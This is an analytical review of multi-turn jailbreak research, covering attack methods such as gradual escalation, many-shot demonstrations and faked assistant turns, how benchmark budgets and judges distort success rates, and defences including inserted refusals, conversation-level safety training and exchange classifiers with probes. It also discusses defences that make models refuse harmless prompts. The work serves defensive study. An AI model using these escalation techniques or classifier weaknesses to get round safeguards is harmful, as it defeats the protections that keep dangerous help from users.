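A multi-turn attack usually involves more attempts than its number of turns suggests. The attacker may retry a refused turn, restart the conversation, or prepare several strategies and keep whichever works. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, May 2026) measured how much these extra attempts matter for five published methods, using 159 harmful requests and four models. It reported results for each method in its original configuration, with up to 50 exchanges, and again with at most ten exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarts.

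Averaged over the four models, the smaller budget lowered the success rate of ActorBreaker by 29 percentage points, XTeaming by 23 and CoA by 20. The smaller budget affected these methods most because they switch to a different plan or go back to an earlier point when a conversation isn't working. FITD's rate fell by only 4 points, and Crescendo's hardly changed.

The choice of judge mattered even more for some methods. Each method came with its own judge model, so Zhang and colleagues rescored the same answers and counted a success only when three judges agreed. FITD's success rate against GPT-4o fell from 86.8 to 17.6 per cent. The results for GPT-5 show the effect of both controls.

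| Method | Original budget, own judge (%) | Small budget, own judge (%) | Original budget, three judges (%) | Small budget, three judges (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 81.1 | 45.9 | 20.8 | 11.3 |
| FITD | 71.1 | 65.4 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| XTeaming | 56.6 | 31.8 | 37.7 | 25.2 |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2 | 15.1 | 25.8 | 10.7 |
| Crescendo | 24.1 | 24.8 | 19.0 | 18.3 |

Crescendo rose from last under the original conditions to second under the strictest ones, while FITD fell from second to last. The gap between the best and worst methods shrank from 57 points to 18. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026) similarly found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts was enough to reverse the order of two attacks.

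Requiring three judges to agree discards a real success whenever one of them misses it. The last two columns may therefore be too low, and the change in ranking is more informative than the values themselves. The smaller budget limited exchanges, retries and restarts together, and every attack was still a conversation. Zhang and colleagues' comparison can therefore show how much the methods gained from extra searching, but not how much they gained from context.

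### More attempts, more mistaken successes

Extra attempts also give a judge more chances to make mistakes. Suppose the judge in the library example wrongly counts 3 per cent of harmless answers as revealing an ending. If the assistant gives 20 harmless answers, the chance that the judge counts at least one as a success is 46 per cent. If a study scores every answer in a conversation but only one answer in its single-turn test, these errors alone could make conversations look more dangerous.

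*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* includes a no-attack baseline, in which the researchers sent the original requests several times unchanged. The measured success rate was 100 per cent with a check for common refusal phrases, 50 per cent with a judge model, Qwen3, and 42 per cent in an informal review by hand. Plain repetition may therefore have succeeded on close to half of the requests, which is a high baseline for any attack to beat. The study does not establish whether the model sometimes complies when a request is repeated, or whether repetition just produced more incoherent answers that the judge wrongly counted as successes.

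Better judges would reduce the problem, but their reliability seems to depend on the model under test. In MultiBreak, Llama Guard, a model trained to classify unsafe text, counted 83.3 per cent of the first trials against the small DeepSeek model as successes, while GPT-4o-mini counted 26.6 per cent. When Song and colleagues had people check a sample, Llama Guard had flagged 60 per cent of the harmless answers as harmful. GPT-4o-mini had flagged none of them, but it agreed with the people only 13.4 per cent of the time, so it must have missed most of the harmful answers.

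The same GPT judge's verdicts matched human verdicts on 88.6 per cent of answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A ranking of models by attack success may therefore partly reflect how accurately the judge classifies each model's answers.

### Whether MultiBreak's two arms were matched

Early comparisons of single-turn and multi-turn attacks did little to match the effort behind them. *M2S* (2025) cites results in which people attacking over several turns succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time, while automated single-turn attacks on strong defences succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time. Skilled people differ from automated programs in many ways besides the number of turns. The circuit-breaker figures have a similar weakness because they came from separate studies.

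MultiBreak made a more careful comparison. It contains 10,389 prompts of two to six turns, covering 2,665 harmful goals. Song and colleagues grouped the goals by number of turns, used another system, ADV-LLM, to write single-turn prompts for the same goals, and tried each prompt once. The multi-turn prompts succeeded more often, and their advantage grew with the number of turns. In the categories where single-turn prompts had done worst, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by up to 44.8 per cent.

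The two arms had the same goals and the same number of trials. The multi-turn prompts were written in advance, so the attacker couldn't adapt to the model's replies, as attackers usually can in a conversation.

But Song and colleagues had put most of the effort into the multi-turn prompts before the test began. They had generated these prompts over several rounds, tried them on a group of models, kept those that succeeded, rewritten borderline ones and retrained the generators on the successes. The single-turn prompts came from a different generator and did not go through this selection. The two judge models that scored the comparison had also helped select the multi-turn prompts, so the selection could have favoured prompts whose answers those judges tended to misread.

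If the library tested its assistant with fifty conversations, chosen from a thousand because they had worked on similar assistants, and fifty untested single questions, the conversations would probably succeed more often even if a single question could be just as effective. For a fair comparison, Song and colleagues would have needed to put single-turn prompts through the same rounds of selection, with the same judges. Without that, the result is compatible with a real effect of context but gives a poor estimate of its size.

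*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) matched effort during the attack by limiting multi-turn methods to five turns and giving single-turn methods roughly as many calls to the target model. One single-turn method could revise its prompt up to five times based on the target's replies, as a multi-turn attacker can, but each revision started a new conversation, so the target had no history of the earlier attempts.

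### The same request with a different history

The most direct control is to send the same final request with and without the earlier turns, an equal number of times. The door-in-the-face experiment used this control for earlier refusals, with ten trials in every condition. This is harder for gradual escalation, because a final question such as "Which of them had the key?" means little by itself. The experimenter needs a version that names the novel and the characters, and should use it in both arms.

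*SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, August 2026), a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks with its own experiments, compares three ways of making a harmful request: sending it directly, repeating it with minor rewording after each refusal, and leading up to it through related safe questions. Conversations with repeated requests were about as long as those that escalated.

| Model | Direct request (%) | Repeated request (%) | Gradual escalation (%) |
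|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 34 | 37 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43 | 45 | 82 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 18 | 71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 9 | 44 |

Repetition within a conversation had little effect. For GPT-4o, the whole series of repetitions raised the rate from 12 to only 18 per cent, while one extra independent attempt would have raised it to 23. The length of the conversation and the number of requests therefore can't easily explain the much higher rates for escalation, which is fairly good evidence that the content of the earlier turns matters.

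The gap between escalation and repetition may exaggerate the conversation's effect. Repeating a refused request fills the context with refusals, which could make the model more likely to keep refusing. The escalation method was FITD, whose measured success depended more on the judge than that of any other method in MT-JailBench. A lenient judge would raise escalation's score more than repetition's, because escalation produces more partial answers for it to accept. Adding a condition with an equally long and friendly conversation about an unrelated topic would show how much of the gap comes from avoiding refusals.

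Shuffling the history tests whether its order matters. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues placed the same number of earlier questions before a harmful request and made them increasingly harmful, repeatedly mild, or random in order. Across seven older models, the average success rates were 89, 77 and 60 per cent respectively. On Llama 3, the rising order succeeded 82 per cent of the time, against 46 for mild questions and 48 for random order. But on two versions of Vicuna, an early open chat model, repeated mild questions worked exactly as well as rising ones. Order seems to matter for some models, while for others a related history seems to be enough, even if it doesn't escalate.

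In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) tested how much of the earlier conversation a successful attack needs. They took the attacker's messages from a successful conversation, deleted the earliest ones, and sent the rest unchanged in a new conversation, where the model wrote new replies. They then looked for the shortest sequence that still reached the same score.

In 111 successful five-turn attacks on Llama 3.3 70B, the shortest sequence that still worked contained, on average, 51 per cent of the original messages, or between two and three of the five. For two-turn attacks, the averages imply that the last message alone was enough in 54 per cent of cases for one of the methods tested and 64 per cent for the other. In those cases, the first turn may have helped the attacker to work out what to ask, but the attack worked without it in the conversation.

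If the reader needed an hour to arrive at her final three questions, she could perhaps have got the same ending by asking only those three. Most of the hour would then have gone on searching for the right questions. The last three would still have depended on one another, so context built up over a few turns could still have contributed to the effect.

The procedure probably underestimates how much history an attack needs. For a five-turn attack, Wei and colleagues could try sequences of one to five messages and take the shortest that worked, so a lucky reply to one message would make the other four seem unnecessary. They acknowledge that repeated replays would give more robust estimates. Replaying each sequence twenty times and comparing success rates would also show whether a longer history makes success more likely when a shorter one sometimes works.

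All of these comparisons also need blind judging, meaning that the judge does not know which condition produced an answer. *SEMA* (2026) takes a step towards this by scoring only the final answer in both single-turn and multi-turn attacks. Each attack then has only one chance to be misjudged, but the final answer may be hard to interpret in isolation. A judge who sees only "The nephew had the key" can't tell that it reveals a murderer, but showing the judge the whole conversation would reveal the condition. Someone else could instead summarise the information the user obtained, and the judge could compare that summary with the original goal.

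### How recent models fare

The broadest recent comparison comes from Cisco, which sells security products and has a commercial interest in showing that models need protection. In *Proprietary Problems* (27 May 2026), Conley and Chang tested 15 closed models from five companies with 30,090 single-turn prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks, without the filters and special instructions that a finished product might add. The table shows nine of the 15 models.

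| Model | Single-turn success (%) | Multi-turn success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19 | 11.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74 | 24.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74 | 23.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10 | 73.35 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98 | 43.47 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15 | 88.30 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05 | 7.89 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61 | 28.87 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91 | 30.85 |

Cisco concludes that a single-turn success rate does not reliably predict how a model behaves when an attacker can adapt. The table supports that conclusion, but its columns come from different sets of attacks, and the attacker could adapt only in the multi-turn set. The difference between the columns is therefore not the effect of adding turns. In Amazon's three Nova models, success was 26 to 35 points lower in the multi-turn attacks, which would be unlikely if those attacks were the single-turn prompts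 with extra opportunities.

Comparisons within the multi-turn column are safer, because every model faced the same kind of test. Rates were 11 to 16 per cent for the five Claude models and 12 to 25 per cent for the four GPT-5 models. Small differences deserve little weight, though. Each conversation contained almost five attacks on average, and attacks in the same conversation are unlikely to be independent, so a margin of error calculated as if they were will be too narrow.

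The closest comparison is between the two versions of Grok, one with reasoning turned on and one with it off. With the rest of the test unchanged, the multi-turn success rate was 45 points lower with reasoning on, and the single-turn rate was 10 points lower. Reasoning may help a model connect a request with the turns before it, which would explain why the multi-turn rate fell more. But reasoning may also help with difficult requests in general, and the multi-turn rate had further to fall.

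Some five-turn attacks still work on newer models. In October 2026, Wei and colleagues tested two attack methods on 159 harmful requests, with GPT-4o as the judge. The first method succeeded on 13.8 per cent of the requests against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 46.5 per cent against Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The second succeeded on 8.2 and 26.4 per cent, respectively. When the first method could continue its failed conversations for another five turns, its totals rose to 22.0 and 54.7 per cent. These totals are lower than the roughly 26 and 71 per cent expected from two independent five-turn attempts at the original success rates.

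## What defences reveal about the causes

A defence can test an explanation of why an attack works. If models give harmful answers because they copy the demonstrations in their context, a defence that stops the copying should reduce those answers. It should also leave useful in-context learning intact. A defence that stopped a model from using its context at all would block the attack whatever the cause, so its success would not show that copying was responsible.

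### One refusal at the end of the prompt

Chen and colleagues derived a defence from their fine-tuning account. The software inserts a single demonstration, a harmful request followed by a refusal, between the user's question and the model's reply. The demonstration is the same for every user, and the model's weights don't change. In the library example, the assistant would read the forty revealed endings, then the reader's real question, then a short exchange in which someone asks who killed the countess and the assistant declines to say.

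Chen and colleagues tested this on two small open models and two commercial ones. The table shows the success of the many-shot attack and of Crescendo, the form of gradual escalation discussed earlier, on one of the study's two sets of harmful requests.

| Model | Many-shot, no defence (%) | Many-shot, defended (%) | Crescendo, no defence (%) | Crescendo, defended (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5 | 4.2 | 77.0 | 0.0 |
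| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5 | 3.5 | 48.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 10.2 | 4.5 | 46.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5 | 4.2 | 57.0 | 0.0 |

The side effects were very small. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, Llama refused 9.2 per cent with the extra demonstration and 9.0 per cent without it. Its average score on seven tests of ability, two of which used long documents, fell from 33.9 to 33.6. The extra text added about 0.05 seconds to a prompt with 64 demonstrations.

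These figures need some caution. The study gives 39.5 per cent as Qwen's undefended rate with 32 demonstrations in one place and with 256 in another. Success also fell to zero for both conversational attacks, on all four models and both collections of requests. Sixteen zeros out of sixteen is a surprisingly clean result, and another group should try to reproduce it. The study did not test attacks designed to get around the added demonstration. It shows that the model kept its general abilities, but provides little evidence on whether in-context learning survived, because it gives no separate score for learning a new task from examples in the prompt.

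### Recent text or temporary fine-tuning

The defence's success is weak evidence for the theory behind it. In the theory, the refusal acts as a small fine-tuning step that opposes the harmful steps, and the formula averages all the steps regardless of order. If the theory is right, a refusal should help about equally wherever it appears.

The refusal's position mattered greatly. With no defence, the many-shot attack succeeded against Llama 63.5 per cent of the time. A refusal at the start of the context reduced this to 58.0 per cent, one in the middle to 42.5 per cent, and one at the end to 4.2 per cent. An older method that inserts ten safety examples reduced it only to 55.0 per cent, so the number of refusals can't be what matters most. Fine-tuning on one example after another can favour the latest example, but the small-step approximation leaves out any such effect of order.

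A further problem is that activations draw only on earlier tokens, so a refusal placed after the user's question can't change the question's activations. It can affect only what follows, including the first word of the reply. The refusal therefore doesn't push the question back to the harmful side of Chen and colleagues' picture, even though they describe the defence as adding a correction to the question's own activation.

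One proposed explanation for why a single refusal can outweigh many harmful answers is that refusals occupy a small, concentrated region of the activations, which gives each one an unusually strong influence. The experiments don't measure that influence. A simpler explanation is that the model gives more weight to recent text, which fits the separate finding that harmful demonstrations had the most influence when they came just before the final request.

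But recency can't be the whole explanation either. The same refusal comes immediately before every reply, so a model that simply repeated what the assistant had just done would also refuse mathematics problems. Llama's score on school mathematics fell only from 78.1 to 77.8, so the model evidently still distinguishes questions that deserve a refusal from those that don't. This fits the narrow form of consistency described earlier, which is limited to requests of the same kind.

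Two controls would make the result much more informative. The first would put a harmless exchange of the same length in the final position, to measure how much of the effect comes from separating the harmful examples from the reply. The second would replace the refusal with a plain reminder to check the request for harm. If the reminder worked as well as the refusal, the defence would depend little on learning from demonstrations.

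The effect may also depend on the model. In Jordan's experiments, an unrelated refusal made two Claude Opus models more willing to comply with a later request, although the later requests were for negative opinions, not dangerous information. A fixed refusal on another subject could conceivably also make some newer models more compliant, but Chen and colleagues did not test those models.

### Cleaning role markers and training against the pattern

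A many-shot attack presents invented answers as though an assistant had given them. A company that runs a model can make this harder by removing role markers from user input, so that only the company's software can mark a turn as the assistant's. If the library removed these markers, forty invented exchanges would reach its assistant as one long message from a reader. An attacker could still label the turns within that message with ordinary words.

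Ackerman and Panickssery tested this cleaning alone and together with the fine-tuning that flattened the power law in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows the share of replies that a judge model rated appropriate after the largest number of demonstrations tested (28 for the third set and 48 for the others).

| Question set | Original model (%) | Markers cleaned (%) | Fine-tuned (%) | Both (%) |
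|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, same source as training | 56 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
| Harmful questions, second source | 71 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Harmful questions, third source | 79 | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| Insults | 4 | 27 | 100 | 99 |

On harmful questions, cleaning the markers alone was enough. This is surprising, because Anil and colleagues found that the attack strengthened at about the same rate when they changed the labels. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that their small model had trouble recognising that the unfamiliar labels marked turns in a conversation. If so, cleaning would help a larger model less. Insults are easier to recognise as a pattern whatever the labels look like, which may be why cleaning helped much less against them.

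Measurements of surprisal explain these percentages. For insults, cleaning alone raised the surprisal line but left its slope at −0.013, while cleaning and fine-tuning together gave a slope of +0.005, so further demonstrations made an insulting answer slightly less likely. For harmful questions from the training source, the slope was still −0.013 with both defences. The researchers extended the line for the fine-tuned model and estimated that the attack would begin to work again at around 256 demonstrations, or roughly 32,000 tokens. That is four times as much text as this model can process, but many current models can process far more.

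To test whether the fine-tuned model could still learn from examples, the researchers gave it rows of sixteen ones and zeros, each followed by sixteen labels reading "even" or "odd". The prompt contained no instructions, so the model had to learn the task from the examples alone. With 1 to 64 examples, it did essentially as well as the original model.

This is the clearest evidence from any of these defences that developers can weaken harmful pattern copying without weakening in-context learning as a whole. Anil and colleagues had worried that the two might be inseparable, since both followed similar power laws. But the evidence is narrow, because the training data included some number-sequence tasks that the researchers had added to protect in-context learning, and labelling digits is very different from picking up a style or a specialist's conventions.

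Fine-tuning also reduced mistaken refusals on a set of 200 harmless but suspicious-looking requests, and it did not significantly change scores on a standard conversation test. But in side-by-side comparisons of replies from ordinary long conversations, one of the judges preferred the original model in 53 per cent of cases and the fine-tuned model in 22 per cent. The fine-tuned model had lost some of its explanatory style. Ackerman and Panickssery think more varied harmless training data would fix this.

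They also tried to stop the model from treating the invented answers as its own. They looked for directions in its activations that distinguish a user's words from the assistant's, then shifted the activations along them. Small shifts had no effect, and larger ones disrupted ordinary use of the context along with the attack. If the attack worked only because the model treated the invented answers as its own, correcting this should have stopped it. But the directions may not have captured the distinction well, so this failure isn't strong evidence against the idea.

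### Safety training on whole conversations

If refusals fail in conversations because developers trained them on single questions, training on whole conversations should help. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations of similar length and style. They built the harmful ones with five known multi-turn attack methods.

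Before each reply, the model writes a short assessment of what the user wants, followed by a decision to comply or refuse. Reinforcement learning then gives a reward of 1 if the last decision matches the kind of conversation and a reply follows, and 0 otherwise. The researchers know the right decision in advance because they built each conversation from a harmful or harmless starting request. A chat that began as a plan to discover the murderer would have "refuse" as its target, even if the last message asked only about a key. Requiring a reply stops the model from earning rewards by writing only "refuse".

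| Measure | Llama, before (%) | Llama, after (%) | Qwen3, before (%) | Qwen3, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies, average of five attack sets | 59.9 | 90.4 | 46.1 | 93.4 |
| Safe replies, attacks written by people | 38.0 | 58.5 | 22.3 | 75.2 |
| Harmless prompts refused, XSTest | 10.0 | 20.4 | 7.2 | 26.4 |
| Harmless prompts refused, XSB | 30.0 | 54.4 | 15.6 | 56.8 |

Ma and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as modest, which seems too generous because both models refused more than half of the harmless prompts in XSB, a second test of mistaken refusals. A variant that used a judge model to set the reward reduced helpfulness by a similar amount in Llama and by less in Qwen3.

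Three of the five attack sets, including the one written by people, used methods absent from the training data. Training transferred very well to the automated attacks in these sets and less well to the human-written ones. This fits uneven generalisation, since human-written conversations probably differ more from the training examples. All the attacks were fixed scripts, so no attacker could adjust to the trained models' replies.

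The researchers also removed parts of the procedure to see which mattered. Without the assessment, the model lost relatively little safety but refused more harmless prompts. Without the explicit decision, it was less safe on every attack set, and less safe than the untrained model against human-written attacks. When the researchers forced the decision to be "refuse", the reply was safe in every case, even before training.

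This bears on whether models fail to recognise harm or recognise it and answer anyway. Writing an assessment did not provide most of the protection, as it should have if recognition were the only problem. The model also needed a step that turned its assessment into a decision. This supports the view that models are often worse at refusing than at recognising harm, but it isn't conclusive, because the assessments themselves may have become less accurate when no decision depended on them. It would help to know how often the model correctly described a user's aim and then complied.

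In the same comparison, training Llama to separate harmful from harmless activations gave more uneven results. The model replied safely to 97.9 per cent of one set of automated attacks but only 52.0 per cent of the human-written ones. Circuit breakers, which also act on activations, had a similar weakness in conversations that built up gradually. Conversation-level training has also worked to some extent in models that read images. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) reports that a method that takes account of the conversation turn reduced attack success against Qwen2.5-VL from 48.92 to 28.06 per cent while preserving helpfulness.

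### What single-message training can do

A stricter test of uneven generalisation is to train a model without conversations and see whether it still becomes safer in them. Li, Li and colleagues (*TRACE*, 2026) trained five open models on 400 single harmful requests, each paired with a safe answer and a rejected one, then measured how often seven kinds of multi-turn attack succeeded.

Their method uses the refusal direction described earlier to decide which words of a safe answer deserve most attention. For each token, it compares the probability given by the original model with the probability given by a copy in which refusal no longer works. The difference in log probability, r, shows how closely that token is tied to refusing. Each token also receives part of the credit for those that follow:

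credit for this token = r + λ × credit for the next token

Suppose the library assistant answers "I can't say", and r is 0.5 for "I", 4 for "can't" and 1 for "say". With λ at 0.5, the credit is 1 for "say", 4.5 for "can't" and 2.75 for "I". "I" gets far more credit than its own value of 0.5 because it leads into a refusal. Training then gives more weight to tokens with high credit and makes the most suspicious parts of the rejected answer less likely.

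In Llama-3.1-8B, the average success rate after this training was 27.1 per cent. Direct preference optimisation on the same 400 examples, the best of seven other methods, left it at 58.9 per cent. The credit for later tokens seems to have mattered, since success was 43.6 per cent when λ was 0 and each token counted only for itself.

The trained model also refused more harmless requests, 17.23 per cent of the safe prompts in XSTest compared with 5.48. A model that refuses more of everything will resist more attacks, so a fair comparison should use models that refuse safe prompts at similar rates. At one setting, the method refused 12.15 per cent of the safe prompts, close to a rival method's 11.75, but its attack success rate was 31.3 per cent compared with the rival's 59.3. Greater caution therefore can't explain most of the difference in attack success.

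If these results hold, how far refusal training generalises depends both on the range of examples and on which parts of the answer the training reinforces. This complicates the simple form of mismatched generalisation, in which a model fails to refuse in conversations because it never saw refusals in them during training. The results also give some support to the idea that conversations weaken a refusal signal that training can strengthen in advance.

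However, the original Llama-3.1-8B and the original Qwen-3.5-27B have the same success rate, to two decimal places, on each of the study's seven attacks. At least one of those rows is presumably a copying error, and Li and colleagues should check the tables before anyone relies on exact differences.

### Classifiers that read the whole exchange

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and have a second system check what it reads and writes. Anthropic's version began with *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, called a constitution, and had language models generate training examples from it. They used these to train one classifier to check the user's input and another to check the model's answer as it was written and stop it partway through if necessary.

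These classifiers are designed to block universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get detailed answers to most questions in a field, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Someone with little training would need reliable answers to many questions to build such a weapon, so an occasional lapse matters less than a method that works every time. The classifiers were not designed to stop a model from writing insults or helping with plagiarism.

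Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 to people who could find a universal jailbreak for a prototype defence. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype refused too many ordinary requests to be practical. A later version refused more than 95 per cent of simulated attacks on chemical-weapons questions, compared with 14 per cent for the model alone. It raised refusals of real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model.

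A classifier given only the answer can't detect what "The nephew had the key" reveals. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the separate checks with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with everything before it. They then added a lightweight first check that passes only suspicious exchanges to a more compute-intensive classifier. In the final version, the first check is a probe that uses the activations of the model it protects.

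People paid to attack the systems searched for serious vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got a system to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| System | Vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Real queries refused (%) | Computing cost (first system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073 | 100 |
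| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038 | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036 | 27.8 |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050 | 3.5 |

The final system had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, and nobody found a universal jailbreak for it in about 1,700 hours. But all the counts are small. If the exchange classifier were no better than the separate ones, it would do at least this well about one time in four. The corresponding chance for the final system is about one in seven. These estimates treat the attempts as independent, which they probably weren't. The evidence that the newer systems use less compute is much stronger than the evidence that they are more robust.

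The final system uses 3.5 per cent as much computation as the earlier classifiers; the figure is not relative to the model it protects. Cunningham and colleagues compare its refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent reported in 2025, but the table gives 0.073 per cent for a system of the older design, which is probably the fairer comparison.

A separate classifier can block an answer whether the model copied a pattern, misjudged the request or had no training for it, so we can't infer from its success which of these happened. A probe is more informative because it reads the protected model's own activations. Of about 7,000 recorded attempts to get weapons information, only about 1.4 per cent got past a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, nearly as few as got past a classifier built from a complete small language model. The model's activations must therefore contain a good deal of information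 about harm, even when someone is trying to disguise it.

This seems to conflict with the finding that a probe classified harmful answers at the end of gradual conversations as harmless. The training may explain the difference. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their probes on isolated exchanges, whereas Anthropic trained its probe on exchanges from a process that also generates long and multi-turn attacks. Gradual escalation also makes it especially difficult to train a probe from labels that cover whole conversations. If two readers begin with the same questions about the house, only one goes on to ask about the key, and each conversation's label applies equally to every word, the probe will learn to treat their shared opening as half suspicious. Anthropic's training method instead concentrates on the words that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful, so the probe can treat the opening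 as harmless and still flag what comes later.

Not all the recorded attempts were gradual conversations. The probe could flag harm at any point in the answer, so it may have done so only after the model had begun to comply. It also isn't clear how many of the recorded exchanges contained a harmful answer, so 1.4 per cent may not be the share of harmful answers that the probe missed. The result shows that information about harm is available, but not that the model used it when deciding to answer.

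### The cost to legitimate users

The defences differ in what they change and what they need access to. The figures below come from different tests, so a larger fall in one row doesn't mean that method is better.

| Defence | Cause addressed | Access needed | Measured effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single refusal at the end | Pattern copying, according to its designers | The prompt | Many-shot success on Llama from 63.5 to 4.2% | About 0.05 seconds; almost no extra refusals |
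| Cleaning role markers | Pattern copying | The software that prepares the input | Appropriate replies to one harmful set from 56 to 99%, but to insults only from 4 to 27% | No retraining |
| Fine-tuning on many-shot examples | Pattern copying | The weights | Appropriate replies to insults from 4 to 100% | About 4,000 examples; a less popular style |
| Training on whole conversations, with an explicit decision | Uneven generalisation, and failure to act on recognised harm | The weights | Safe replies on Llama from 59.9 to 90.4% | Harmless XSTest prompts refused from 10.0 to 20.4% |
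| Weighted training on single requests | Uneven generalisation | The weights, and a copy without refusal | Average success on Llama of 27.1%, against 58.9% for preference optimisation | Safe XSTest prompts refused from 5.48 to 17.23% |
| Activation capping | Persona drift | The activations | Harmful answers to role-based attacks down by nearly 60% | No overall fall in ability scores |
| Exchange classifier with a probe | None in particular | The activations and a second model | One serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts | 0.05% of real queries refused |

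A low average refusal rate can hide a high rate for a few people. Suppose one query in a hundred came from scientists who work with dangerous substances, and every refusal fell on them. A rate of 0.05 per cent for all users would then be 5 per cent for the scientists. Anthropic's probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers it was compared with, which is one reason to have a second classifier check what it flags. OpenAI's safeguards, as Cunningham and colleagues describe them, begin with a fast check of whether a conversation concerns biology. That step would flag nearly every biologist, so the later steps have to separate biologists from attackers.

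The evidence that the trained models kept their other abilities is also weaker than it looks. Ma and colleagues measured general ability without the formatting that marks turns in a chat, and they acknowledge that scores measured this way barely change with safety training. Li and colleagues tested knowledge and common sense, but not whether their models could still learn a new task from examples.

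The hardest case is a legitimate user whose context looks like an attack. A cataloguer might give the library assistant forty plot summaries that include the endings and ask it to write the forty-first in the same style. To help her, the assistant would have to learn the style and reveal an ending, which is also what an attacker would want. If it refused, it would resist the pattern at the expense of useful in-context learning, and testing it with single harmless questions wouldn't reveal the problem. Researchers could pair contexts like hers with attacks that contain the same number of demonstrations, and measure how often each defence blocks the legitimate requests and the attacks.
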